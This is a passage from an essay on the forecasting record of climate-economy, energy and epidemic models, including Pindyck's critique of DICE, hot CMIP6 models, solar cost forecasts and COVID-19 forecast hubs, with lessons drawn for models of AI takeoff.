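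Climate sensitivity is a better comparison, because it does have a true value. Warming changes clouds, ice and water vapour, which cause further warming. If a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause warming of $\lambda_0$ without these feedbacks, and $f$ is their combined strength, the total is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{1-f}.$$

Suppose $\lambda_0$, the warming without feedbacks, is 1°C. Raising the feedback $f$ from 0.6 to 0.7 raises total warming from 2.5°C to 3.3°C, and raising it to 0.8 gives 5°C. A small error in a strong feedback therefore becomes a large error in the forecast. Takeoff models have the same problem, and the term $1/(1-f)$ also appears in Kwa's model, where $f$ is the share of research that AI can do.

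Pindyck's harshest criticism is of the damage function. DICE multiplies output by

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1+\pi_1 T+\pi_2 T^2},$$

where $T$ is the warming and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are parameters. No economic theory implies this shape, and Pindyck says Nordhaus made it up "out of thin air". Modellers usually choose the parameters so that a few degrees of warming costs a few percent of output, which is the common view. Nordhaus supported those numbers by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had taken them from a survey of integrated assessment models.

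A function that looks reasonable for mild warming can be badly wrong for severe warming. Two damage curves, one depending only on $T^2$ and the other only on $T^3$, can both be set to a 2% loss of output at 3°C. Their losses are then 0.9% and 0.6% at 2°C, and 3.5% and 4.6% at 4°C. Few economists could tell from evidence in that range which curve is right, but at 7°C the losses are 10% and 21%.

Modelers must also choose whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Cutting growth from 2% to 1.8% a year leaves the economy 18% smaller after a century, while a 2% loss in the level of output leaves it only 2% smaller. Pindyck cites a study by Dell, Jones and Olken of 136 countries over 50 years, in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates but not levels. DICE's damage function assumes that warming reduces the level of output but not its growth rate.

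These gaps matter most for catastrophes. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely amounts of warming do too little damage to justify a high carbon price, so the case for strict policy depends on a small chance of disaster. We can learn almost nothing about that chance from the models, because their builders based the damage functions on mild warming. Planners for AI takeoff face a similar problem, because the very fast takeoffs they have most reason to worry about are also the furthest from any data.

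Finally, Pindyck thinks that a big model makes all this guesswork look like science, which is also a danger in AI papers. His example in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) is the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which predicted economic decline as the world ran out of oil, metals and other resources. People trusted them partly because they ran on a computer. But on Pindyck's own account, their main fault was that they left out how scarcity raises a resource's price, which leads people to use less of it and look for substitutes. Adding this well-supported economics would have improved the models, even if it made them more complicated.

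### Monte Carlo simulation and unknown equations

Pindyck argues that nobody knows which distributions modellers should use when they draw unknown parameters at random, and that the choice matters even when the distributions look alike. In earlier work he took three plausible distributions for future warming and gave them the same mean and variance. Because their shapes differed, they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

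The equations are a more serious problem. Suppose a modeller draws thousands of values for $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and calculates the average loss at each temperature. The modeller then decides that damage rises faster than the square of temperature, replaces $T^2$ with $T^3$, and gets a very different average. The first simulation could not have revealed this problem, because every draw used the same equation. More draws would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Pindyck concludes that we learn nothing from applying arbitrary distributions to an arbitrary function.

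This is right about the headline probability but too strong about everything else. A simulation can show which inputs deserve more research, and it can reveal consequences the modeller hadn't noticed, such as the link in Davidson's model between an easier target and a shorter takeoff. Modellers can also draw equations at random along with the numbers, as Puy and colleagues did with two formulas for evaporation, though this helps only with equations somebody has thought of.

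In his published conclusion, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, Pindyck prefers a simple sensitivity analysis of the key parameters. He still thinks the models are useful in teaching, because they help people understand how the climate and the economy interact.

For policy, he would drop the damage function and ask climate scientists and economists directly about catastrophes. In his illustration, they might give a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in fifty years, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is

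$$0.2(10\%) + 0.1(30\%) + 0.05(50\%) = 7.5\%.$$

The next step is to calculate $B$, the present value of avoiding these outcomes, and $\Delta E$, the total reduction in carbon dioxide emissions needed to avoid them. The social cost of carbon is then roughly $B/\Delta E$. If $B$ were \$50 trillion and $\Delta E$ a trillion tons, it would be \$50 a ton. Pindyck compares this to Cold War planning, when nobody had data on the chance of nuclear war but analysts could still use plausible estimates to judge arms control agreements.

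The method still depends on the discount rate, as he acknowledges. Discounted over fifty years, an expected loss of 7.5% shrinks to 4.6% at a rate of 1% and to 0.7% at 5%. Also, $B/\Delta E$ is the average benefit per ton of a huge cut in emissions, while the social cost of carbon usually means the damage from one additional ton. And the experts may be wrong. The method's advantage is that anybody can see the handful of numbers behind the answer, change one and redo the calculation.

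Pindyck still sees a case for climate policy. He thinks of cutting emissions as insurance against a disaster, and people buy insurance without knowing the exact odds.

### What the models' defenders answer

Pindyck names John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock as economists who might find his verdict too harsh. He sets out the main arguments for using the models. Every model simplifies, and the climate and the economy affect each other in so many ways that unaided intuition is likely to go wrong. Governments have to set some carbon price, so an imperfect model may be better than none. Experts who give opinions without a written model are presumably using one in their heads, where nobody else can inspect it.

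Pindyck answers that the equations are already the modeller's opinions, so a complicated model only hides them. That is a fair complaint about a large, poorly documented model. It is less convincing about DICE, because Nordhaus wrote down the damage function, which let Pindyck criticise it. Cooke (2012) also criticised the model's underlying equation for economic growth as implausible over such long periods, and proposed a different family of equations. Critics could not have examined an expert's hunch this way. The defenders' argument therefore supports writing a model down, but not making it too large for outsiders to follow.

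Modellers have also tried to fix the models' weak parts. Cai, Judd and Lontzek built a version of DICE in which the planner makes decisions under uncertainty, instead of running the same deterministic model many times. Later models let the planner learn about climate sensitivity and adjust policy. Lemoine and Rudik studied how tipping points and extreme outcomes change the best decision. Other economists have used weather records to estimate how heat affects farming, deaths and growth.

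These repairs deal with uncertainty better than with the missing evidence. The damage function stays arbitrary even if the planner learns about it sensibly, because weather records can't show what happens over the fifty years after a 5°C rise. Those records cover fairly short periods and small changes in temperature.

### Six models with the same uncertain inputs

Gillingham and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters compared with the choice of inputs. They used six models, including DICE, FUND and the much larger IGSM, which links an economy with many sectors to a full simulation of the earth system. Each modelling team ran its model with five values each of population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, for 125 combinations. The researchers then fitted a smooth surface to each model's results and used it to estimate the outcomes for a million random draws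 of the three inputs, because running the larger models that many times would have taken too long.

Assuming very little climate policy, the six models' median forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from 3.6°C to 4.2°C. DICE gave 3.75°C, close to the average of 3.79°C. The extra regions and sectors in the bigger models hardly changed the central temperature forecast, although they are necessary for questions about a particular region or industry. Modellers had compared their results for years and may have revised them to match, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. The models differed more at the extremes, with a 95th percentile of 5.0°C in one and 6.2°C in another.

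For temperature, uncertainty about the inputs was much larger than the disagreement among models. The standard deviation of the six models' averages was 26% of the total standard deviation, so differences among models accounted for about 7% of the variance. A forecaster who treated the spread among models as the whole uncertainty would have understated the uncertainty almost fourfold. The same mistake is easy to make when several AI forecasts give similar dates.

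Productivity growth, meaning growth in output per person, contributed most to the uncertainty in nearly every result. The team surveyed economists about it and used a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. If growth is one standard deviation higher for 90 years, the economy ends up about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be. Productivity growth was also the least carefully studied of the three inputs.

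For the social cost of carbon, by contrast, differences among models accounted for 80% of the total standard deviation, or 64% of the variance. The median was \$18 a ton in DICE, \$15 in WITCH and only \$2 in FUND, which has a different damage function. The other three models had no damage function, so the team left uncertainty about damages out of the study. The paper's general finding that parameters matter more than structure therefore doesn't hold for the social cost of carbon, the result that depends most on the damage function, which Pindyck singled out.

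The roughly ninefold gap between DICE and FUND also counts against Pindyck's claim that the choice of model hardly matters once someone has chosen a discount rate. The gap is smaller than the one between Nordhaus and Stern, but it is large enough to matter when setting a carbon tax.

### How the early climate models did

The physical half of these models has a much better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Most of the early projections came from simple models of the earth's energy balance. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

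A climate forecast can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller expected. To separate the two, the team compared warming with forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated

$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1, the implied response is 1.85°C. A projection passes this test if its temperature responds to forcing as the real temperature did, even if it assumed the wrong emissions. Fourteen of the 17 passed.

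The most famous case is the projection James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario predicted about 54% too much warming. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mostly because it overestimated methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. A critic who looked only at the temperature would have blamed the model's physics for an error that came largely from the emissions it assumed.

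The correction doesn't improve every model's score. Several projections from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the predicted warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. The two errors roughly cancelled. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill score of 0.91 for temperature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, but it scored 0.41 for its response to forcing. Adding the missing gases without the ocean delay would have improved the description of the atmosphere but probably made the temperature forecast worse.

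Removing the errors in forcing made more projections consistent with observations but didn't raise the average skill score across all the projections, which was 0.69 on both tests. RealClimate (2019) points out that the correction is uncertain, mainly because scientists don't know exactly how much sunlight-reflecting pollution has offset the warming. It also notes that different influences can warm the planet by different amounts even at the same forcing.

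A forecast of no change is an easy baseline to beat in a warming world, but extending the recent trend would have done even worse, because researchers in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for the previous few decades. The physical models predicted the change of direction, which a trend line couldn't, and they did so with very little detail because they contained the mechanism that mattered most.

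More detail didn't reliably bring more skill either. One of Hansen's 1981 projections scored 0.87 for its response to forcing, equal to the best score of any later and more complex model. The comparison is rough because the projections cover different years. Most of the skill in projecting the planet's average temperature was there by 1981, though later models also forecast rainfall, regional climate and much else that a simple energy balance can't.

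### Newer models that ran too hot

Around 2020, climate researchers released a new generation of large models, known as CMIP6. According to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*, more sophisticated treatments of clouds, water and ice seem to have raised the warming that some of these models predict. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 27% of the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than any in the previous generation, and 18% had a sensitivity above 5°C.

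Other evidence counted against the most sensitive models. A 2020 review combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of individual physical processes, and found that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age did poorly there too. E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting* quotes one of the researchers, Zhu, who thought that a model that failed such a test would probably overestimate future warming.

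Better descriptions of individual processes apparently made some models worse at predicting total warming, perhaps because the older, cruder descriptions had offset errors elsewhere in the models. This doesn't mean the new cloud physics was wrong, and CMIP6 improved on CMIP5 in other ways.

Until then, the IPCC had mostly averaged the models, weighting them equally. For its 2021 report, it used studies that weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined the results with an emulator, a much simpler model tuned to the best evidence on climate sensitivity. Correcting the detailed models with independent data and a simple model lowered the projected warming over the rest of the century by 15% to 29%, compared with a plain average of the new models.

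The correction covered little besides global temperature and sea level, so researchers who needed local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the large models. Some used them without adjustment. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes a study that predicted a mass extinction of ocean species based on 18°C of warming by 2300, an outcome the article calls extremely unlikely. Carbon Brief explains two ways around the problem. Researchers can discard models whose response to carbon dioxide lies outside the likely range, which removes about 40% of them, or they can look at what each model predicts at 2°C of warming, whenever that happens, which makes the speed of warming much less important.

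### Energy models and the price of solar power

Integrated assessment models also have to forecast the cost of clean energy, and their record is terrible. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost \$100 in 2010 cost about \$20 in 2020, whereas it would have cost \$77 at the average projected rate and more than \$53 even in the most optimistic projection.

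A much simpler method did better. Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-w}.$$

Here $X$ is cumulative production, $C$ is the cost, $C_0$ and $X_0$ are their starting values, and $w$ comes from past data. Each doubling of $X$ lowers the cost by the same percentage. Way and colleagues report that a forecast published in 2010 using this formula predicted 2020 solar costs far more accurately than any projection from the big models at the time.

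Many of the big models also contained Wright's law, but their builders restricted its effects. Cheaper solar power leads people to install more of it, which makes it cheaper again. In a model whose planner can foresee this, solar power may take over faster than seems physically or socially possible. To prevent that, modellers limited how fast solar power could spread and set "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and real prices have repeatedly fallen below them. Every such limit made clean energy look more expensive and slower to spread, so the errors could not cancel out.

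These results need some qualification. The teams intended their figures as projections, not forecasts, though governments used them to plan. The models also do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. And Way and colleagues tested their method assuming the forecaster already knows how much of each technology people will install, which is a large part of what a forecaster wants to predict.

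Even so, the evidence for the simple method extends well beyond one success with solar power. Its developers had tested a version with error bars on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead from data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Way and colleagues avoided more elaborate versions that add patents or research spending, because the data are scarce and extra parameters can cause overfitting.

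Those tests can't show why costs fall. A formula in which cost drops by a fixed percentage each year forecasts about as well as Wright's law. The two give nearly the same curve while production grows exponentially, but when production slows, only Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly too. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which formula is right, but past forecasts give it little reason to prefer either.

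Simple curves can be biased too. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Wagenvoort (2026) finds in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions, but also identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves.

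### Which lessons carry over to AI

The early climate models succeeded with little data because physicists had already tested their main equations elsewhere. Laboratory measurements show how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the conservation of energy holds at any temperature. Modellers could therefore predict conditions outside the historical record with some confidence. Models of AI takeoff have no comparable law relating effective compute to the share of research that AI can do.

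In this respect, AI automation curves are like damage functions. A forecaster chooses a convenient shape, fits it to the early stages of automation, and then relies on it near 100%, where small differences matter most. Suppose two curves agree until AI does half of all research tasks, but at some later level of effective compute the first gives 90% and the second 95%. In Kwa's model, each remaining task then gets ten times as many people under the first curve and twenty times as many under the second. Forecasters should therefore run their models with several shapes and report the results separately if they differ widely.

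AI modellers could more easily adopt the method that Hausfather and colleagues used. AI companies' spending on chips, like emissions, depends on investors, governments and wars. If modellers publish forecasts for several levels of chip supply, critics can later check whether the model predicted progress correctly for the level that occurred. Otherwise a trade embargo could make a good model of research look wrong, or two errors could cancel, as in 1970, and hide a model's flaws.

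The hot models show that improving a model's parts does not necessarily improve the whole. Climate scientists caught the problem because they could compare the models with temperature records, ice-age evidence and studies of separate processes. Takeoff modellers have no past takeoff to test against, but they can still check some parts of their models before combining them, for instance by measuring how much AI speeds up engineers or how well it chooses experiments.

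The solar forecasts show most directly the risk of adding conservative limits to a model by hand. Kwa's three conservative assumptions all shift the forecast in the same direction, as floor costs did for solar. They may still be right, and Kwa states them openly. But a limit that a modeller adds because the results look too extreme needs its own evidence, and readers should also see the forecast without it.

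Wright's law beat the detailed models for solar power, but this doesn't show that a trend line will beat them for AI takeoff. Solar power has a feedback loop too, but it had been running for decades at a fairly steady strength, so the historical trend already included its effect. The record of AI progress includes little of the feedback that a takeoff would bring.

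## Scored comparisons of epidemic models

Epidemics resemble takeoff more closely than solar power does because their feedback changes strength over time. Cases grow exponentially at first, as each infected person infects others, then more slowly as people become immune or start avoiding one another. Health agencies have also had many teams forecast the same epidemic and scored all the forecasts by the same rule. Epidemics are therefore the best available test of whether modeling mechanisms improves forecasts of a process with feedback.

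### From three equations to simulated people

The basic mechanistic model, SIR, divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who are infectious and $R$ who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infectious people recover. Their ratio, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the average number of people the first patient infects.

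At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of $\beta-\gamma$. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between the two parameters but not their ratio, $R_0$. Suppose one disease has $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and another has $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. In both, infections double every three and a half days. But $R_0$ is 3 for the first and 1.67 for the second, and if nobody changes their behaviour, the first eventually infects 94% of the population and the second 68%. Telling them apart early requires measuring how long patients stay infectious.

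Modellers often add a fourth group, people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on, which turns SIR into SEIR. Agent-based models simulate individual people, each with a household and perhaps a school or workplace where they meet others. A modeller can then close the simulated schools and leave the workplaces open. SIR has only one contact rate for everybody, so it can't represent that choice directly. Agent-based models also need many more inputs than SIR.

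### How a forecast gets its score

Recent comparisons mostly use the weighted interval score, or WIS, for which lower is better. Forecasters give ranges as well as a central estimate. Suppose a range runs from $l$ to $u$, the forecaster puts the chance of an outcome outside it at $\alpha$, and the outcome is $y$. The score for that range is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

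The first term penalises wide ranges and the other two penalise misses. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% range from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width adds 20 points and the miss of 10 adds 40, for a score of 60. A range from 20 to 80 would also have scored 60, all of it for width. If the outcome had been 50, the narrower range would have scored 20 and the wider one 60. On a 95% range, each unit of a miss adds 40 points instead of 4, so the score penalises false confidence heavily.

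The WIS combines the scores for several ranges with the error of the median forecast. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

### Four invented Ebola epidemics

In 2015 researchers ran a forecasting contest on simulated epidemics, so that they would know the true process behind the data. The organisers simulated four outbreaks with an agent-based model of Liberia that represented individual households (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*). They then added reporting errors and removed records, as would happen in a real emergency. Eight teams forecast weekly cases up to four weeks ahead, at five dates in each outbreak. The teams knew that the simulated authorities would try to control the disease, but not how or when.

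The models had between 2 and 27 parameters, and the number had no relation to accuracy. One of the two most accurate models had 2 parameters and the other had 6. Both allowed the transmission rate to drift without modeling the cause, and both teams fitted them only to recent data. The least accurate model also had 2 parameters, and was a logistic curve that its team fitted to the whole outbreak. After the contest, the team added one parameter that allowed growth to be slower than exponential, and the forecasts improved significantly.

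The logistic curve also had some of the narrowest error ranges, averaging about 10% of its central forecasts. A transmission model with eight parameters had poor central forecasts too, but its ranges were much wider and among the best calibrated. This fits Hjort's result that a narrow model tends to understate its uncertainty, although eight teams are too few to establish a pattern.

Across all four outbreaks, the median model's average error was 40%. A standard statistical baseline that extrapolated from the last three weeks had an error of 57%. An ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models, had an error of 27% when the organisers gave more weight to models that had done well so far, and no single model did better overall.

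The organisers also tested the model that had generated the epidemics. People who didn't know its settings fitted it to the distorted data, and its error was 24%. So the right equations, with all their detail, had an error only about three percentage points lower than a mixture of simpler and partly wrong models. The comparison is rough, because the people fitting the true model worked after the contest and knew its geography, but didn't use the written situation reports that the teams had received.

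Detail also couldn't make up for misleading data. In the fourth outbreak, random reporting errors made cases seem to fall while the epidemic was still growing. Every model, including the true one, missed the rise that followed.

Early in an epidemic, officials most wanted to know how large it would get, but this was among the hardest things to predict. At the first forecast date, estimates of the final size were wrong by 260% to 800%. By the second, just before the peak, they were within 10% to 20%. AI takeoff forecasters are still at a stage equivalent to the first date or earlier.

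A contest to forecast a real epidemic gave weaker evidence for simpler models. *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* reports that simpler models seemed to beat more complex ones at forecasting the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, through the Americas. The organisers call that analysis cursory.

### Seven seasons of influenza

Influenza returns every year, so researchers can score the same models repeatedly. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven US seasons. The models forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that involved flu-like symptoms.

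The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened, so higher is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to one outcome and 20% to another would score 0.40, while one who gave 50% to both would score 0.50. The team compared the three best statistical models with the three best mechanistic ones, all of which were based on compartments like those in SIR:

| What the models forecast | Statistical | Mechanistic |
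|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Start of the season | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Height of the peak | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Week of the peak | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The statistical models scored slightly better on most targets, but the team considered the differences too small to matter much in practice. Modeling how flu spreads didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, even those of the peak.

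Reich and colleagues suggest that the data were part of the reason. The number of visits for flu-like illness depends on when people see a doctor, how doctors diagnose them and how clinics report the visits. Transmission equations don't include these factors, so a flexible statistical model may have an advantage. Many mechanistic modellers add a statistical correction for this reason.

Later seasons fit that explanation. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reviews the contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Statistical models generally did better when the target was flu-like illness. In more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type of model was consistently better. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found both statistical and mechanistic models among the best and among the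 worst. Hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu are a more specific measure of flu, which should help mechanistic models. But the teams and their methods also changed, so the new target may not explain the difference.

AI forecasters have a similar measurement problem. When companies survey employees about how much AI helps them code, the answers depend on how employees judge their own work as well as on how useful the AI is, and a takeoff model has no equation for that judgement.

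Errors in the data could matter far more than the type of model. When the first published figure was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points too low, the scores of four of the best models fell by an average of 0.29, almost five times the largest difference in the table. Revisions that big were rare, but smaller ones were common in some regions.

### Deaths from COVID-19

Reich and colleagues warn against applying their results to pandemics, because teams had tuned the models to seasonal flu. A new disease is a better comparison for takeoff. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from academics, companies and individuals. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, including the hub's own ensemble and a naive baseline that forecast no change from the latest week's deaths.

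Only 18 of the 28 models beat the baseline. The ensemble came first, with 39% less error than the baseline, and the two best single models had 37% and 36% less. The worst model had more than three times the baseline's error. The leading models included some with explicit mechanisms and others that mostly extended past patterns. Some used extra data, such as people's movements, but others did about as well without it.

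Most models were overconfident. Half of the 28 had 95% ranges that contained the outcome less than 80% of the time, and three had ranges that did so less than 35% of the time. The ensemble's ranges contained 90% of outcomes.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. The biggest reason was that the teams hadn't allowed enough for deaths to start rising again.

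However, more COVID-19 models beat the baseline at longer range, 11 at one week ahead and 19 at four. In the flu comparison, 15 of the 22 models beat the baseline in at least six of the seven seasons at one week, but only 7 did at four. The choice of baseline probably explains much of this difference. The flu baseline was the average of past seasons, which is about as accurate four weeks ahead as one. The COVID-19 baseline assumed no change, which becomes less accurate every week that an epidemic grows. A takeoff model could likewise look skilful against a forecast of no progress and poor against a forecast that the current trend continues.

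Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Hospitals most need a warning at these turning points. But as Cramer and colleagues point out, judging models mainly on them would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes, most of which never happen.

These contests compare whole teams, which differ in their data, fitting methods and skill as well as their equations. To isolate the effect of a mechanism, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it, as the M5 organisers did with holidays and promotions. The hub didn't collect such experiments. Its results show that detailed models had no consistent advantage in practice, but not whether any particular mechanism helped.

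### What ensembles add

The COVID-19 ensemble produced the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model. It scored best overall because its forecasts were rarely bad, and it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. In an average, one team's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If $n$ forecasts are equally accurate and unbiased, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average, as a share of one forecast's typical error, is

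$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Averaging ten independent forecasts reduces the typical error to 32% of a single forecast's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and even an unlimited number of forecasts would only lower it to 71%. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds that the errors of COVID-19 models were highly correlated, and recommends giving priority to models that add different information over those that copy existing approaches. Correlated errors are also a problem for takeoff models, since all seven described earlier leave out any limit on training data.

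Forecasters with a long record of past seasons can also use it to weight the models. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* reports that in the 2017–18 flu season, an ensemble of 21 models with weights based on past seasons did better on average than each of its components and the CDC's simple average of all the contest entries. COVID-19 had no past seasons to base weights on. Cramer and colleagues report that more complex ways of combining the COVID-19 forecasts gave modest gains in accuracy but less consistent results. The hub first used a plain average and then the median, which CDC's *Behind the Model* describes as its current method.

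Averaging models' predicted ranges can also hide disagreement. Suppose one model is almost certain that 1,000 people will die and another is almost certain that 3,000 will. Averaging their ranges gives a near-certain forecast of about 2,000 deaths, which neither model predicts. Statisticians can instead use a linear opinion pool, which averages the models' probabilities and gives roughly even odds of 1,000 or 3,000 deaths. If takeoff models disagree because their equations differ, the pool represents that disagreement better.

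### CovidSim's 940 parameters

CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government in March 2020 to suppress the coronavirus instead of letting immunity build up. In 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań measured how much the model's 940 input parameters affected its output.

Many of the model's 940 parameters, including many vaccine settings, had no effect on the COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial's modellers, the team chose 60 to vary, narrowed these to the 19 that affected the results most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two sets of policies. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths under one set and two-thirds under the other: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how soon they isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contact. The team did not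 vary the other 880 parameters, so the figure of 19 depends partly on expert judgement about what to leave out.

They also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty. They divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, then compared the average of this ratio for the model's results with the average for its inputs. The inputs averaged 0.195. The results averaged 0.61 under one set of policies, about three times as much, and 0.39 under the other, about twice as much.

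A single run can't show how much the results vary. Imperial's published run gave 8,700 deaths under the stricter policies. The average of the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many deaths. Even this range was too low to match the actual death toll, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Varying the 19 parameters couldn't correct assumptions that every run shared, such as the level of infection at which the government would impose restrictions.

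Imperial's modellers hadn't claimed that these runs would accurately predict deaths over the coming months. Their main conclusions, that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, could hold even if the projected death toll was far off.

The 940 parameters did less harm than their number suggests, because few of them mattered and interactions among the 19 that did accounted for at most about 20% of the variance. But most of the detail did little to improve the forecast of deaths. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* runs a more complex transmission model with three reasonable sets of inputs and finds that the results differ from one another more than their average differs from a simpler model's result. The paper similarly concludes that the extra complexity adds little for policy and makes the model harder for officials to understand.

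### Lockdowns, vaccines and other changes

The case for a mechanistic model is strongest when somebody plans to intervene in the epidemic. A curve fitted to early cases might forecast next week well, but a government can't use it to work out how strict a lockdown has to be. In SIR, infections start to fall if the lockdown reduces contacts by more than $1 - 1/R_0$. That threshold is 67% for the first disease in the earlier example and 40% for the second, although their early case counts look the same. The modeller still has to measure the infectious period, because a guess could lead them to recommend a lockdown that fails.

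The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub produced scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under stated conditions, such as high vaccination and a more contagious variant, whereas a forecast estimates what will happen. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 rounds of these projections, each covering 3 to 12 months. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two possibilities for one uncertain factor with two for another.

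In 14 of the 19 cases the researchers could check, the actual value fell between the two values the scenarios assumed. But in half of the rounds, an unexpected variant arrived and invalidated the assumptions, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

The researchers scored only the weeks and scenarios that had stayed closest to reality, 31% of the total, to separate errors in the models from errors in their assumptions. Hausfather and colleagues did much the same for climate models. On these weeks and scenarios, the ensemble had 39% less error for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths than a forecast of no change. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 41% for the typical single model. The ensemble did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those used much more recent data.

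Choosing the scenarios afterwards may have made the projections look better than they were, because the ordinary forecasters didn't get four attempts. Also, in 43% of the comparisons, the projections whose assumptions were closest to the truth weren't the most accurate.

Changes of direction remained hard to predict. The ensemble correctly classified cases, admissions and deaths as rising, steady or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It predicted only 24% of the increases. The scenarios assumed roughly the right contagiousness for the Delta variant, but the projections still got the wave's size and timing wrong. They did much better on the first Omicron wave, for which modellers had early data from South Africa.

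The evaluation doesn't test the mechanistic models' main advantage, which is that they estimate how much difference an intervention makes. The hub's projections informed the US decision in 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. Nobody could observe the same autumn without that recommendation, so Howerton and colleagues didn't score the estimated benefit. A model that forecasts total deaths well can still be wrong about how many deaths a vaccine prevents. Similarly, if a government used a takeoff model to choose a limit on chips, the model could be wrong about the limit's effect even if it forecast dates well.

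### Forecasting models written by AI

AI systems now write some of the best epidemic models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on data, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. ERA produced 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's ensemble and every other individual model.

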